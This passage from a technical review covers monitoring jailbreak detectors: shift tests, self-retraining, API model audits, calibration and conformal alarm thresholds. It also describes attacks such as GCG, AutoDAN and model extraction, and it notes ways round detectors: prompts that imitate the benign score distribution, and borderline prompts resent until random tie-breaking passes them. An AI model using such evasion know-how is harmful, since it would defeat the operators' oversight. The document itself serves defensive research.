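A purely benign reference set breaks the second condition, but a weaker result from Lipton and colleagues still applies. If the prompts come from the same distribution as before, so do the outputs of any fixed classifier. A real change in the distribution of outputs therefore shows that the prompts have changed in some way, though the prompts can also change without affecting that distribution.

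### How much do labels lose compared with scores?

An operator who receives scores instead of flags may be able to detect attacks that leave the flag rate unchanged. Lipton and colleagues point out that a classifier's probabilities can work even when the matrix computed from its labels has no inverse.

Suppose the classifier flags prompts that score 0.5 or more, which include 2% of benign prompts and 2% of a new type of attack. But 80% of the attacks score between 0.1 and 0.5, compared with 5% of benign prompts. If attacks make up 1% of traffic, the share of prompts in this middle band rises from 5% to 5.75%. The operator could detect the rise with about 5,500 prompts if they had decided beforehand to watch that band.

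Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared scores with labels on two collections of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (objects and animals). They trained a classifier with ten classes and then altered some or all of the test images, for example by rotating them, adding noise or removing part of one class. Two versions of the test used the same kind of classifier:

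- With scores, they ran a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each of the ten class probabilities. This test finds the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of two samples. To allow for running ten tests, they required each to meet a threshold of 0.5% instead of 5%.
- With labels, they used a chi-squared test, which compares how many images the classifier put in each class.

| Test images | Shifts detected from scores | Shifts detected from labels |
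|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 3% |
| 50 | 47% | 12% |
| 100 | 47% | 22% |
| 500 | 65% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 46% |
| 10,000 | 79% | 57% |

Scores from 50 images were about as useful as labels from 1,000. Labels cannot contain more information than the scores that produced them (the data processing inequality), but lost information does not explain the whole gap. Rabanser and colleagues also tested the same scores with maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares the average similarity of items within each sample with their similarity across the two samples. With 1,000 images, MMD detected only 50% of shifts, barely more than the 46% detected using labels. An operator with scores therefore has to choose a suitable test to benefit from them.

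The loss could also be different for a jailbreak classifier with two labels, which gives one independent score per prompt instead of nine.

Shifts were hard to detect when only a small share of the images had changed, even with scores. When 10% of the images had changed, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests detected 54% of shifts with 1,000 images and 66% with 10,000. When all of them had changed, the tests detected 84% and 86%. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that looking for individual outliers might work better when only 10% have changed. Jailbreaks may well make up less than 10% of a chatbot's traffic.

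A detected shift may also be harmless. The tests found a difference between MNIST's standard training and test sets, which people usually treat as random samples of the same data. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right, but this does not harm the classifier's accuracy.

To find out what had changed, Rabanser and colleagues trained a second classifier to tell new images from old ones, then looked at the images it was most confident were new. After an alarm, an operator could do the same with prompts and read the top 50. This would quickly show whether the new prompts came from locksmiths or jailbreakers. An attacker who can see or guess the scores could still write prompts that match the benign distribution, and Rabanser and colleagues do not offer their tests as a defence against worst-case attacks.

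### Jailbreaks that change over time

The JailbreaksOverTime dataset from Piet and colleagues offers partial evidence of how quickly real jailbreaks change. Its benign prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot. About 3,000 of its 3,900 jailbreaks use 76 exploits from JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on which exploits worked. Piet and colleagues recovered the votes from 188 archived copies of the site and drew ten jailbreaks for each day, half in proportion to an exploit's votes and half in proportion to how fast its votes were growing. The remaining jailbreaks come from forums and similar sites. The exploits and votes are real, but the daily mix is simulated, and jailbreaks make up 17% of the data, probably far more than in ordinary traffic.

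At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the detector trained on the first month caught 95.8% of jailbreaks over the remaining months and 94.5% in the last one. Piet and colleagues then retrained it at regular intervals, either with correct labels from people or with labels the detector had assigned to the newest prompts.

| Initial labelled data | Retraining | False-positive rate | Caught without retraining | With the detector's own labels | With human labels |
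|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | Weekly | 0.1% | 95.8% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| One week | Weekly | 0.3% | 95.5% | 97.3% | 99.8% |
| One week | Monthly | 0.3% | 95.5% | 95.6% | 99.8% |
| One week | Every two months | 0.3% | 95.5% | 95.5% | 99.6% |

When the detector started with a month of labelled data, its own labels worked as well for retraining as human ones and cost nothing. This was because most new jailbreaks were similar enough to old ones for the detector to label them correctly. With one week of initial data and infrequent retraining, the benefit disappeared. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the version with one week of data did slightly worse when retrained on its own labels than when not retrained.

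Self-labelling cannot help with attacks that the detector does not recognise. Piet and colleagues tested their detector on AutoDAN and GCG attacks, which are not in the dataset, and it caught 9% of the AutoDAN attacks and 12% of the GCG attacks. If a classifier flagged 2% of benign prompts and 9% of new attacks, and attacks made up 1% of traffic, the two-sample test on flags would need about 250,000 prompts to detect the shift.

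For new attacks, Piet and colleagues built a separate monitor that checks whether a suspected exploit works:

1. Run the prompt on a language model and use OpenAI's moderation service to check whether the answer is harmful. If it isn't, stop.
2. Ask GPT-4o-mini to separate the exploit from the payload.
3. Combine the exploit with ten other harmful requests, each for a different type of harm, and run them on Mistral, a small open model.
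4. Flag the exploit if the answers contain at least five types of harm.

The monitor flagged 1% of benign prompts and caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced a harmful answer. Among successful attacks of the unfamiliar types, it caught 51% of AutoDAN prompts and 79% of GCG prompts, compared with 10% and 14% for the retrained detector. When the monitor missed one of these attacks, it was often because GPT-4o-mini couldn't isolate a nonsense suffix.

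This approach needs the model's answers and works on one prompt at a time. It is useful for monitoring traffic because it can find new attacks that a classifier's scores don't show. Staff can then label these attacks and add them to the classifier's training data, which makes the flag rate informative again.

### Tests on batches of prompts

Some recent methods apply two-sample tests to language-model traffic, but they use richer data than a classifier's outputs. *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety*, an ICML 2026 paper, compares the target model's hidden states for a batch of incoming prompts with those for an attack-free reference set. The test adapts to the data and identifies which features of the hidden states differ. On a set of jailbreaks for Llama 3, it detected attacks significantly better than standard two-sample tests did.

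The same test separated the jailbreaks into two groups, those that wrap a request in a scaffold of instructions and those that make it directly. Benign data also contains both kinds of prompt, so a rise in scaffolded prompts could mean more harmless role-play. If the target model is closed, an operator could run this test only on an open surrogate.

*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) describes a detector that needs only the text of the prompts. Model extraction means copying a model by sending it many queries, each of which may look innocent. The detector turns queries into embeddings and uses MMD to compare each batch with batches of past benign queries. It splits those past queries into two pools, one to set the threshold and one to measure the false-positive rate. An operator testing classifier scores could split past prompts the same way, because measuring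 the false-positive rate on the prompts used to set the threshold would understate it.

The most direct evidence on dilution comes from a different design, a monitor that groups related requests and examines them together. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) tests such a monitor on cyberattacks split across many separate conversations. The researchers hid the attacks in 10 or 100 times as many benign conversations, for example 272 harmful ones among 27,200. The grouped monitor caught attacks earlier than one that judged each request alone, with a better balance between missed attacks and false alarms, but it did not catch them all.

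Grouping prompts helps because attacks can make up a much larger share of one group than of all traffic. If attacks are 1% of all traffic but 30% of one group, and the classifier flags 2% of benign prompts and 60% of attacks, the flag rate in that group is 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 60% = 19.4%. A few dozen prompts would be enough to show that this rate is unusually high.

### Has the traffic changed, or the endpoint?

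All of these tests assume that the classifier stays the same. If a provider updates its moderation model and the new version flags 2.58% of benign prompts instead of 2%, an operator who looks only at live traffic will see the same rise as in the first example.

A fixed set of test prompts can distinguish between the two explanations. The operator saves, say, 1,000 prompts, sends them to the endpoint at regular intervals with the same settings, and compares the new scores with the earlier ones.

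| Scores on live traffic | Scores on test prompts | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Changed | Unchanged | The traffic has changed |
| Changed | Changed | The endpoint has changed, and the traffic may have too |
| Unchanged | Changed | The endpoint has changed, perhaps only for prompts that are rare in the traffic, or a change in traffic has cancelled the effect |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Neither has changed in a way these scores can show |

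In the second case, the operator can run a saved sample of old traffic through the new version and use those scores as the reference set. Any remaining difference between the old and new prompts' scores must come from the traffic.

Using the same prompts each time makes the comparison much more sensitive. Suppose the old version flags 20 of the 1,000 test prompts, and the new version flags the same 20 and eight more. If the two versions had been tested on separate samples, flag rates of 2.0% and 2.8% would be weak evidence of a shift, since chance would produce a rise at least that large about 12% of the time. But on the same prompts, all eight changes are added flags. If a change were equally likely to add or remove a flag, the probability of this would be 1/2⁸, or 0.4%.

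Some labels change even when the model stays the same. In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar ran the same prompts while varying how the server grouped them with other requests. This changed 0.51% of the safety labels, compared with 0.14% of the labels for ordinary abilities. At the safety rate, about five of 1,000 test labels would change without any change to the model. An operator can measure this rate by sending the test set twice on the same day and comparing the labels.

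Borderline prompts make the best test prompts, because a small update may leave scores of 0.01 and 0.99 almost unchanged. The test set should also include different types of attack, since it can reveal only changes that affect its prompts.

### Checking which model an API is running

The target model can change too, which would affect any detector tuned to its probabilities. Comparing single answers doesn't work for detecting a change, because even an unchanged model can give different answers to the same prompt. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats detection as another two-sample problem, comparing a sample of answers from the API with a sample from a trusted copy of the model.

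Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, developed a test that needs only one API call per prompt. The ICLR conference published the work in 2026. The test has five steps:

1. Send 100 ordinary user prompts to the API and collect one answer to each.
2. Generate 100 answers to each prompt with an authentic copy of the model on a local machine.
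3. Score every answer. At each position, the local model ranks all possible tokens from most to least likely, and the score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens in the answer.
4. For each prompt, calculate the share of local answers that score lower than the API's answer, breaking ties at random.
5. Check whether the 100 shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If the API runs the same model as the local copy, its answer to each prompt is equally likely to fall anywhere among the local answers when they are ranked by score. If the API's answers score higher than 90% of the local ones on half the prompts, it is almost certainly running something else. The test uses 100 API calls and 10,000 local answers, each up to 30 tokens long.

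Zhu and colleagues compared it with an MMD test that also used 100 API calls, ten for each of ten prompts. They varied the share of requests that a dishonest provider sends to an altered model, and averaged the chance of detection over all shares from 0 to 100%. With a 5% false-alarm rate, a test that could not detect the altered model would score about 0.05.

| Change to the model | Rank-based test | MMD test |
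|---|---|---|
| Hidden jailbreak instructions | 0.86 to 0.90 | 0.75 to 0.82 |
| Quantisation to 4 bits | 0.39 to 0.64 | 0.21 to 0.63 |
| Quantisation to 8 bits | 0.05 to 0.13 | 0.04 to 0.16 |

Both tests usually missed the mildest form of quantisation. This matters because quantisation can weaken a detector, as MULI's results on Llama 2 showed.

In a check of commercial providers, the rank-based test detected differences in Llama 3.2 at two companies in more than 96% of trials. For Mistral on Hugging Face's service, the MMD test detected a difference in every trial, while the rank-based test did so in 19%. The MMD result appeared to be caused by a missing space at the start of each answer. When Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the MMD test detected a difference in 21% of trials. Such a small formatting change could also disrupt a jailbreak detector that reads the first token.

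The rank-based test requires an authentic copy of the model, so an operator cannot use it on a closed model. The operator could instead save answers from the endpoint while the detector is known to work, and compare later answers with them. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) describes a test that could make this comparison. It checks whether a behaviour, such as the toxicity of answers, differs between a baseline and the current model by more than an amount the user chooses. It can run continually while controlling the false-alarm rate, and it detected meaningful changes with a few hundred examples.

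In all of these audits, a pass is weaker evidence than a failure. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied Model Equality Testing to three unofficial services that claim to provide well-known models. One service's "GPT-4o-mini" and "GPT-5" answered mathematics and science questions differently from the official models. According to the paper, passing does not certify a service, because the test covers only the prompts in the sample. A provider could pass on mathematics questions and still run a different model or safety filter for prompts that look like jailbreaks.

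## How should the alarm threshold be set?

An operator can choose an acceptable false-alarm rate, score benign prompts from real traffic, and set the threshold so that only that fraction of them triggers the alarm. This method works for any detector that returns a score, and it needs no jailbreak examples or logits. It does not control how many attacks the detector catches, and the false-alarm rate may not hold if later traffic differs from those prompts.

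### What does a score of 0.9 mean?

A classifier is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. If a jailbreak classifier is calibrated, 90% of the prompts that score 0.9 are jailbreaks.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine guard models on 12 datasets in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. They measured expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, by grouping predictions by confidence and weighting each group's gap by its share of the predictions. Suppose a model makes 80 predictions with an average confidence of 0.95, of which 90% are right, and 20 with an average confidence of 0.60, of which 45% are right. The ECE is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.07, or 7%.

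WildGuard had the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) for classifying prompts, at 14.4%. Most predictions from Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard had a confidence above 90%, which was often too high. On a set of jailbreaks, WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8% and an ECE of 34.9%. That F1 score means at most 13.4% of the verdicts were wrong, so overconfidence can't explain all of the ECE, and some correct verdicts must have had low confidence.

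The meaning of a calibrated score depends on how common attacks are. Suppose a classifier is calibrated on a test set with equal numbers of jailbreaks and benign prompts, so that prompts scoring 0.9 include nine jailbreaks for every benign prompt. In traffic where one prompt in 1,000 is a jailbreak, benign prompts are 999 times as common as jailbreaks, so the ratio at that score becomes 9 to 999. The chance that a prompt scoring 0.9 is a jailbreak falls to 0.9%.

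A threshold also applies only to the setup it was chosen for. The instruction that Chen and colleagues add in FJD changes the first-token confidence. If benign prompts typically have a confidence of 0.9 with the instruction and 0.7 without it, a threshold of 0.8 works with the instruction but flags most benign prompts without it. OxideShield's default of 0.05 has the same problem if an operator changes the classifier or the openings.

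### How many alarms are real?

The version of SPD that Candogan and colleagues tested on GPT-3.5 caught 87.2% of attacks and flagged 10% of benign prompts. Suppose it checks 100,000 prompts, of which 100 are attacks. It catches about 87 attacks and flags 9,990 benign prompts. The share of alarms that are real is

87.2 / (87.2 + 9,990) = 0.87%

There are about 115 false alarms for every attack caught. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.087%, with the same share of attacks caught.

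The AUC does not reveal this problem, because it averages over all thresholds and does not account for how rare attacks are. *PARDEN, Can You Repeat That?* (2024) compares a defence that asks the model to repeat its own answer with a baseline called Classifier-Suffix. Their AUCs on Llama 2 were fairly close, at 0.958 and 0.922, but when each threshold was set to catch 90% of attacks, the false-positive rates were 2.0% and 24.8%. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, the repetition defence raises about 22 false alarms per attack caught, and Classifier-Suffix raises about 275.

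Tehabsim and colleagues found more extreme cases with MTK, a detector that compares a prompt's hidden states with those of known harmful and benign prompts. Against SAA, an attack that adds a suffix to a fixed template, MTK had an AUC of 0.918 on Llama 3 but caught only 0.2% of attacks at a threshold meant to flag 5% of benign prompts. On Llama 2, the share of SAA attacks caught jumped from 11.4% to 100% as the false-positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. A small error in setting the threshold can therefore greatly change the share of attacks caught.

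### Setting a threshold from benign prompts

Suppose an operator has 1,000 benign prompts and wants a false-positive rate of at most 1%. They score all the prompts, then flag any new prompt that scores higher than the tenth-highest of these scores.

This is an example of conformal prediction, a family of methods that turn scores into decisions with known error rates. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, use it to control false alarms in phishing detection. For a new prompt with score s, the conformal p-value is

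p = (1 + number of benign scores ≥ s) / (n + 1)

where n is the number of benign prompts. The detector flags the new prompt if p is at most the target rate, α. With n = 1,000 and α = 0.01, at most nine benign scores can be as high as the new one, which gives the rule above. A p-value of 0.01 does not mean that the prompt has a 99% chance of being an attack. It means that few benign prompts score as high.

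The chance of flagging a new benign prompt is guaranteed to be at most α for any number of calibration prompts and any fixed detector, provided that the new prompt and the calibration prompts are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. With 1,000 calibration prompts and the tenth-highest score as the threshold, a new prompt is flagged only if its score is in the top ten of all 1,001. Every rank is equally likely, so the chance of this is 10/1,001, or just under 1%. Ties can only lower it. Using the 11th-highest score as the threshold, which is one common definition of the 99% quantile, would give 11/1,001, or about 1.1%.

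The 1% is an average over possible sets of calibration prompts. If the scores have no ties, the actual rate for a particular set of 1,000 will be between about 0.5% and 1.7% in 95% of cases. The rate varies more with smaller sets, and Bista and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 examples. Very low targets need more data. A target of 0.087%, at which half of the alarms in the SPD example would be real, requires at least 1,145 prompts. With that minimum, the detector could flag only prompts that score higher than all of them.

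The calibration prompts also have to be benign. If ten unnoticed jailbreaks among them have the ten highest scores, the threshold will be the lowest of those ten scores, and the detector will miss every attack that scores at or below it.

### When benign traffic is different

Exchangeability often fails because public collections of benign prompts are tidier than real traffic. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for a 5% false-positive rate using 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions. On benign prompts from real users in ToxicChat, MTK flagged 11.6% to 27.2%, depending on the target model, and a perplexity filter flagged 12.2% to 17.4%.

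When the researchers set MTK's thresholds on ToxicChat prompts instead, the false-positive rate on other ToxicChat prompts was between 3.2% and 5.4%. But on Llama 2, the average share of attacks caught across 12 types fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. The 96.5% figure had depended on a threshold that would cause far too many false alarms in real use.

If the benign traffic changes by a known amount, the guarantee weakens by that amount. Bista and colleagues give the new limit as α + ε, where ε is the total variation distance between the old and new distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. If 5% of benign traffic switches to a new kind of prompt, such as computer code, the limit can rise from 1% to 6%.

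### Coarse grades and missing scores

An operator who receives only grades has few thresholds to choose from. Suppose a service gives 1,000 benign prompts these grades:

| Grade | Benign prompts | p-value | Flagged at a 1% target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5 | 0.6% | Yes |
| Medium | 25 | 3.1% | No |
| Low | 70 | 10.1% | No |
| None | 900 | 100% | No |

The operator can flag only the "high" prompts, even though the target false-positive rate would allow more alarms. If 15 benign prompts had been graded "high", the p-value for that grade would be 1.6%, which is above the target, so the detector could never raise an alarm. If a service returns only a flag, the operator has only one possible false-positive rate.

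Language models can give only a few distinct scores even when they are free to choose any number. In the phishing tests, Claude Sonnet 4 used 11 and GPT-4o used ten. The target false-positive rate was 1%, but a threshold chosen in the usual way on validation data gave Claude a rate of 4.0%. The conformal threshold lowered this to 0.8%, but it also reduced the share of malicious emails caught from 93.8% to 87.5%. For GPT-4o, the conformal threshold reduced the share caught from 88.7% to 56.4%, which Bista and colleagues consider too low to use.

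Two remedies raised the share caught. Averaging three GPT-4o scores, sampled at a temperature above zero, produced more distinct values and raised the share to 73.2%, compared with 28.5% for a single sampled score. Breaking ties at random raised it to 80.0%, but 17.2% of decisions then depended on chance. Random decisions suit jailbreak detection poorly because an attacker could resend a borderline prompt until it passed.

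A missing score can be worse than a coarse one, because no threshold can correct the error if software records an empty reply as a default score. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) asked reasoning models to score prompts within a limit of 16 tokens. The models o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro returned no valid scores in 100 attempts each, because hidden reasoning used up the limit.

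### An audit using paraphrases

*Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests* (Punjabi, 2026) uses a permutation test, which measures how unusual a result would be if the items were shuffled, to check whether classifiers treat benign prompts consistently when the wording changes. If a benign prompt and its paraphrases are exchangeable, the original's score is equally likely to have any rank among them. With nine paraphrases, the original should score highest one time in ten.

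Punjabi tested Granite Guardian, WildGuard, OpenAI's moderation service, ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 4 on 150 benign prompts from XSTest and OR-Bench-Hard. At their default thresholds, the classifiers rejected 5% to 92% of benign paraphrases. These rates would probably be lower on ordinary traffic, because both collections contain harmless prompts that look harmful.

The ranks were not evenly spread. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the p-values and a uniform distribution was between 0.13 and 0.28, where zero is a perfect match. This is evidence against the exchangeability assumption, although ties between scores could cause part of the gap. Paraphrasing may remove the words that make a harmless prompt look harmful. For example, "How do I kill a Python process?" could become "How do I stop a running Python program?", which a classifier may score as less harmful. The original would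 then rank too high too often. *When Safety Blocks Sense* (2025) introduces 10,000 prompts that vary the wording but keep the intent fixed, which could help researchers test the assumption more widely.

Punjabi also proposes Paraphrase-Conformal Calibration (PCC), which sets a separate threshold for each prompt. PCC lowered the false-positive rate on benign prompts to 11–23%, but the share of JailbreakBench attacks caught fell from 36–100% to 10–42%. Llama Guard 4 caught 42%, while the other four classifiers caught only 10–14%, so those four flagged attacks about as often as difficult benign prompts.

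If PCC compares each prompt with its own paraphrases, it will probably miss some harmful prompts. A plain request for bomb-making instructions might score 0.99 in every wording, so the original would not stand out. An attack that depends on exact wording, such as a GCG suffix, would be easier to catch.

PCC tests a conformal method for detecting jailbreaks without logits, but its results are not good enough for most products. Other work covers only part of the problem. Pang, Huang and colleagues (2025) use a single score from a closed model to decide whether to release an answer, withhold it or escalate it. Qian and colleagues calculate conformal p-values for streams of jailbreaks, but from the target model's hidden states. They test whether the attacks come from an unfamiliar source, so their method controls false alarms about new attacks rather than about benign prompts.

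### What to recalibrate after a change

The guarantee applies to one fixed version of the whole detector, including any added instruction, grading prompt or averaging step. After any change, Bista and colleagues recommend freezing the new version, scoring a fresh set of benign examples and calculating a new threshold before using the detector.

| What changed | What the operator should redo |
|---|---|
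| The target model | FJD's temperature and threshold, SPD's training and threshold, and the refusal rates used by sampling methods |
| The safety classifier | Its scores on benign prompts and its threshold |
| The added instruction, opening or grading prompt | The threshold, even if both models are the same |
| The benign traffic | The set of benign prompts and the threshold |

After a change of target model, a stand-alone classifier that checks prompts needs a new threshold only if users also start asking different questions.

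Correcting an old threshold by calculation is less reliable than collecting new prompts. Leong tried giving more weight to old calibration examples that resembled the new traffic. For three of four safety classifiers, the method could tell old and new examples apart so easily that it gave every old example the same minimum weight, and the correction had no effect. Reducing the classifiers' internal values to 32 numbers per text helped in some tests, but an operator who receives only a score doesn't have those values.

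### Blocking or checking again

When most alarms are false, an alarm should usually lead to a second check. Suppose every prompt SPD flags in the GPT-3.5 example goes to another detector, which catches 80% of the attacks it receives and flags 1% of the benign prompts. Out of 100,000 prompts, both detectors would flag about 70 attacks and 100 benign prompts, so 41% of the final alarms would be real. The second detector would have to check about 10,000 prompts, and it would miss 17 attacks that SPD had caught.

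This assumes that the two detectors make unrelated mistakes. If the second detector also tends to misclassify the benign prompts that SPD wrongly flags, it might flag 10% of them instead of 1%, and only 6.5% of the final alarms would be real. The second detector should therefore use different evidence, such as the target model's answer, and the operator should measure its error rate on prompts that SPD has flagged.

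Bista and colleagues use the p-value to choose among several responses:

| p-value | Response | Limit on benign cases that get this response or a stricter one |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.10 | Let through | No limit |
| Above 0.01, up to 0.10 | Review by an analyst | 10% |
| Above 0.005, up to 0.01 | Review by a specialist | 1% |
| 0.005 or below | Automatic block that staff can reverse | 0.5% |

A chatbot operator could replace the analyst with a slower classifier and hold back the answer and any tool use until that check finishes. Immediate blocking makes more sense when the system can't pause a dangerous action, or when the detector has a very low false-positive rate on the operator's own traffic.
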